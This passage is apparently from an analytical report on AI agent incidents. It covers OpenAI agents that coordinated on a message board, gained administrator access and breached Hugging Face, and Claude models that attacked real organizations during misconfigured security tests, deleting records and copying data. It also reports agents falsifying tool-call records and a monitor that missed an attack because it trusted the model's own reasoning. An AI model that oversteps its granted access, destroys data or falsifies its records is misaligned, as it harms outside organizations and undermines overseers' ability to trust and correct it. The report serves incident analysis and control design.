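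OpenAI's agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May, and on 26 June some gained administrator access to an internal system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such early warnings. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they were already cancelled. Someone had therefore responded to the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were behind it.

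The investigators worked from about 1.2 million entries on the message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts. To check how complete the transcripts were, they chose 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Most of the transcripts had small gaps, so together they contained only a little over 90% of the activity.

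Even with this much data, it was hard to attribute actions to particular agents:

- **Names:** Agents made up their own names on the message board. Two agents with the same task used nearly identical ones.
- **Times:** Transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.
- **False entries:** In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some tool calls. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones.
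- **Delegation:** One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received work that led back to it, sometimes through other agents.

The message board was useful because the investigators could compare it with the agents' transcripts. But messages between agents aren't evidence that a person authorized anything. If a company's agents assign each other work this way, a token that records a chain of approved delegations won't show who assigned what. Holding one agent responsible for the attack would also be misleading, since more than 90% of the 533 agents then on the board quickly joined in.

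The findings depended on which transcripts the investigators read. They first received about 285 that OpenAI had selected for signs of intrusion. They later asked for more and got 1,196 from agents that had used the message board. These led them to revise their report substantially. An investigator who reads only the suspicious transcripts may miss how the agents came to work together.

The investigators had six days on site, so they relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also limited the questions they could examine, so the report does not assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. It is still strong evidence of how the agents behaved.

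OpenAI took much longer to establish the full extent of its agents' activity. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reported in late September that the company was still working on it and had just disclosed that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organizations and was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). One lesson in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is to make the controls that prevent, detect and limit attacks independent of one another.

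### Four cases found in old transcripts

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September. The same outside partner had built all the tests. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

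| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it realized they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abandon its task |

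Actions were much easier to attribute here than in OpenAI's case, because a single copy of Claude worked alone in each run and left its own transcript. But nobody had spotted the problem in those transcripts. The Opus 4.6 case happened in January, and Anthropic found it only in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the case because Anthropic overlooked a group of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The review found no further cases as serious as the first four.

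Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it said Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. It now attributes the first three cases to biased reasoning and recklessness.

The new explanation comes partly from experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and showed them different evidence. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorized it. Mythos 5 generally continued even when the evidence that the target was real became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The attacks may have been more likely because the original instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.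 An investigator could run the same kind of experiment on `bank-check`.

Anthropic tested whether its monitoring tools would have caught the three cases it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Claude Code's checker would have blocked two of the three cases. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the targets as simulated on the basis of that reasoning. These results may be too favourable, because Anthropic already knew what the monitors had to find.

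Anthropic says none of this would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, but it also treats Claude's conduct as a failure. It has notified the affected organizations, added monitoring and set new requirements for partners that test its unreleased models. METR has agreed to investigate all four cases independently.

### Which controls failed

Several things went wrong in most of these cases, so it takes some judgment to separate the causes.

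| Failure | Clearest cases | What would plausibly have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: a valid credential didn't show who was using it | Drift, PocketOS | Tokens that work only from approved machines, and a separate credential for each agent |
| Excess permission | Replit, PocketOS, AWS | Tokens limited to one task, separate production systems and a second person's approval |
| Missing or unreliable records | OpenAI | A time for every action, and logs that agents cannot alter |
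| Records nobody acted on | Drift, OpenAI, Anthropic | Alerts about unusual logins, and live monitoring of tests |
| Unclear responsibility | PocketOS, AWS | A named owner for each credential, and a clear record of who approved what |

Excess permission is the most common problem. Even in the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, agents got into systems that their developers had meant to keep them out of. At Replit and PocketOS, a separate identity for the agent would have made the log clearer, but it would not have saved the databases if the agent had kept the same permissions.

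Restricting tokens to approved machines would probably have helped in the Drift theft, because the intruder's requests came from other addresses. It is less clear that tying tokens to a private key would have worked, because the intruder had entered the cloud environment where Drift kept its tokens and might have found the keys there too.

The best control also depends on the kind of harm. Railway's 48-hour delay would have made the loss of PocketOS's database a minor inconvenience, but no delay could have helped Cloudflare once the intruder had copied its support cases. Companies therefore need to be able to undo deletions, but for confidential data they need narrow access and early alerts.

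Better records would have shortened the arguments after these incidents, though they wouldn't have prevented most of them. If Amazon published a trace of the December run, outsiders could see what Kiro proposed and whether an engineer agreed. PocketOS and Railway were able to establish within days what had happened because both companies had evidence of the same request, although they still disagreed about who should have prevented the incident.

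### Incidents that nobody noticed

We can't tell from these cases how often agents cause harm, because they don't include incidents that nobody noticed. Someone will usually notice a deleted database because it causes an outage, but an agent can read a confidential file without disrupting anything. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Read Confidential Records at Indian Firms During Testing* (2026) reports that agents under test read confidential files at several Indian companies. The companies did not detect this, and the cases became known only because the AI providers disclosed them.

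Suppose agents delete 20 databases and improperly read files on 80 occasions. If companies notice every deletion but only a tenth of the improper reads, they will know of 28 incidents. Deletions will make up 71% of the known incidents but only 20% of all incidents. A company that designed its controls around the known incidents would put too much effort into backups and too little into restricting who can read its files.

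Large collections of incidents have the same gap. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security software company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but calculating a rate of harm would require knowing how many agents were running. Incident databases can also contain mistakes. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry partly written by AI, says the Replit deletion caused permanent data loss, although Lemkin had recovered the data.

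Early reports tend to understate how far an incident reached. Google's first advisory on Drift repeated Salesloft's statement that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected. Two days later, Google told all Drift customers to treat every connected token as potentially stolen. Anthropic's count of cases also rose, from three to four.

None of these cases involves an agent that paid the wrong supplier or unfairly rejected a job applicant, but that is poor evidence that such errors are rare. A wrong payment looks like any other payment until a supplier complains, and a rejected applicant may never learn that an agent misread their CV.
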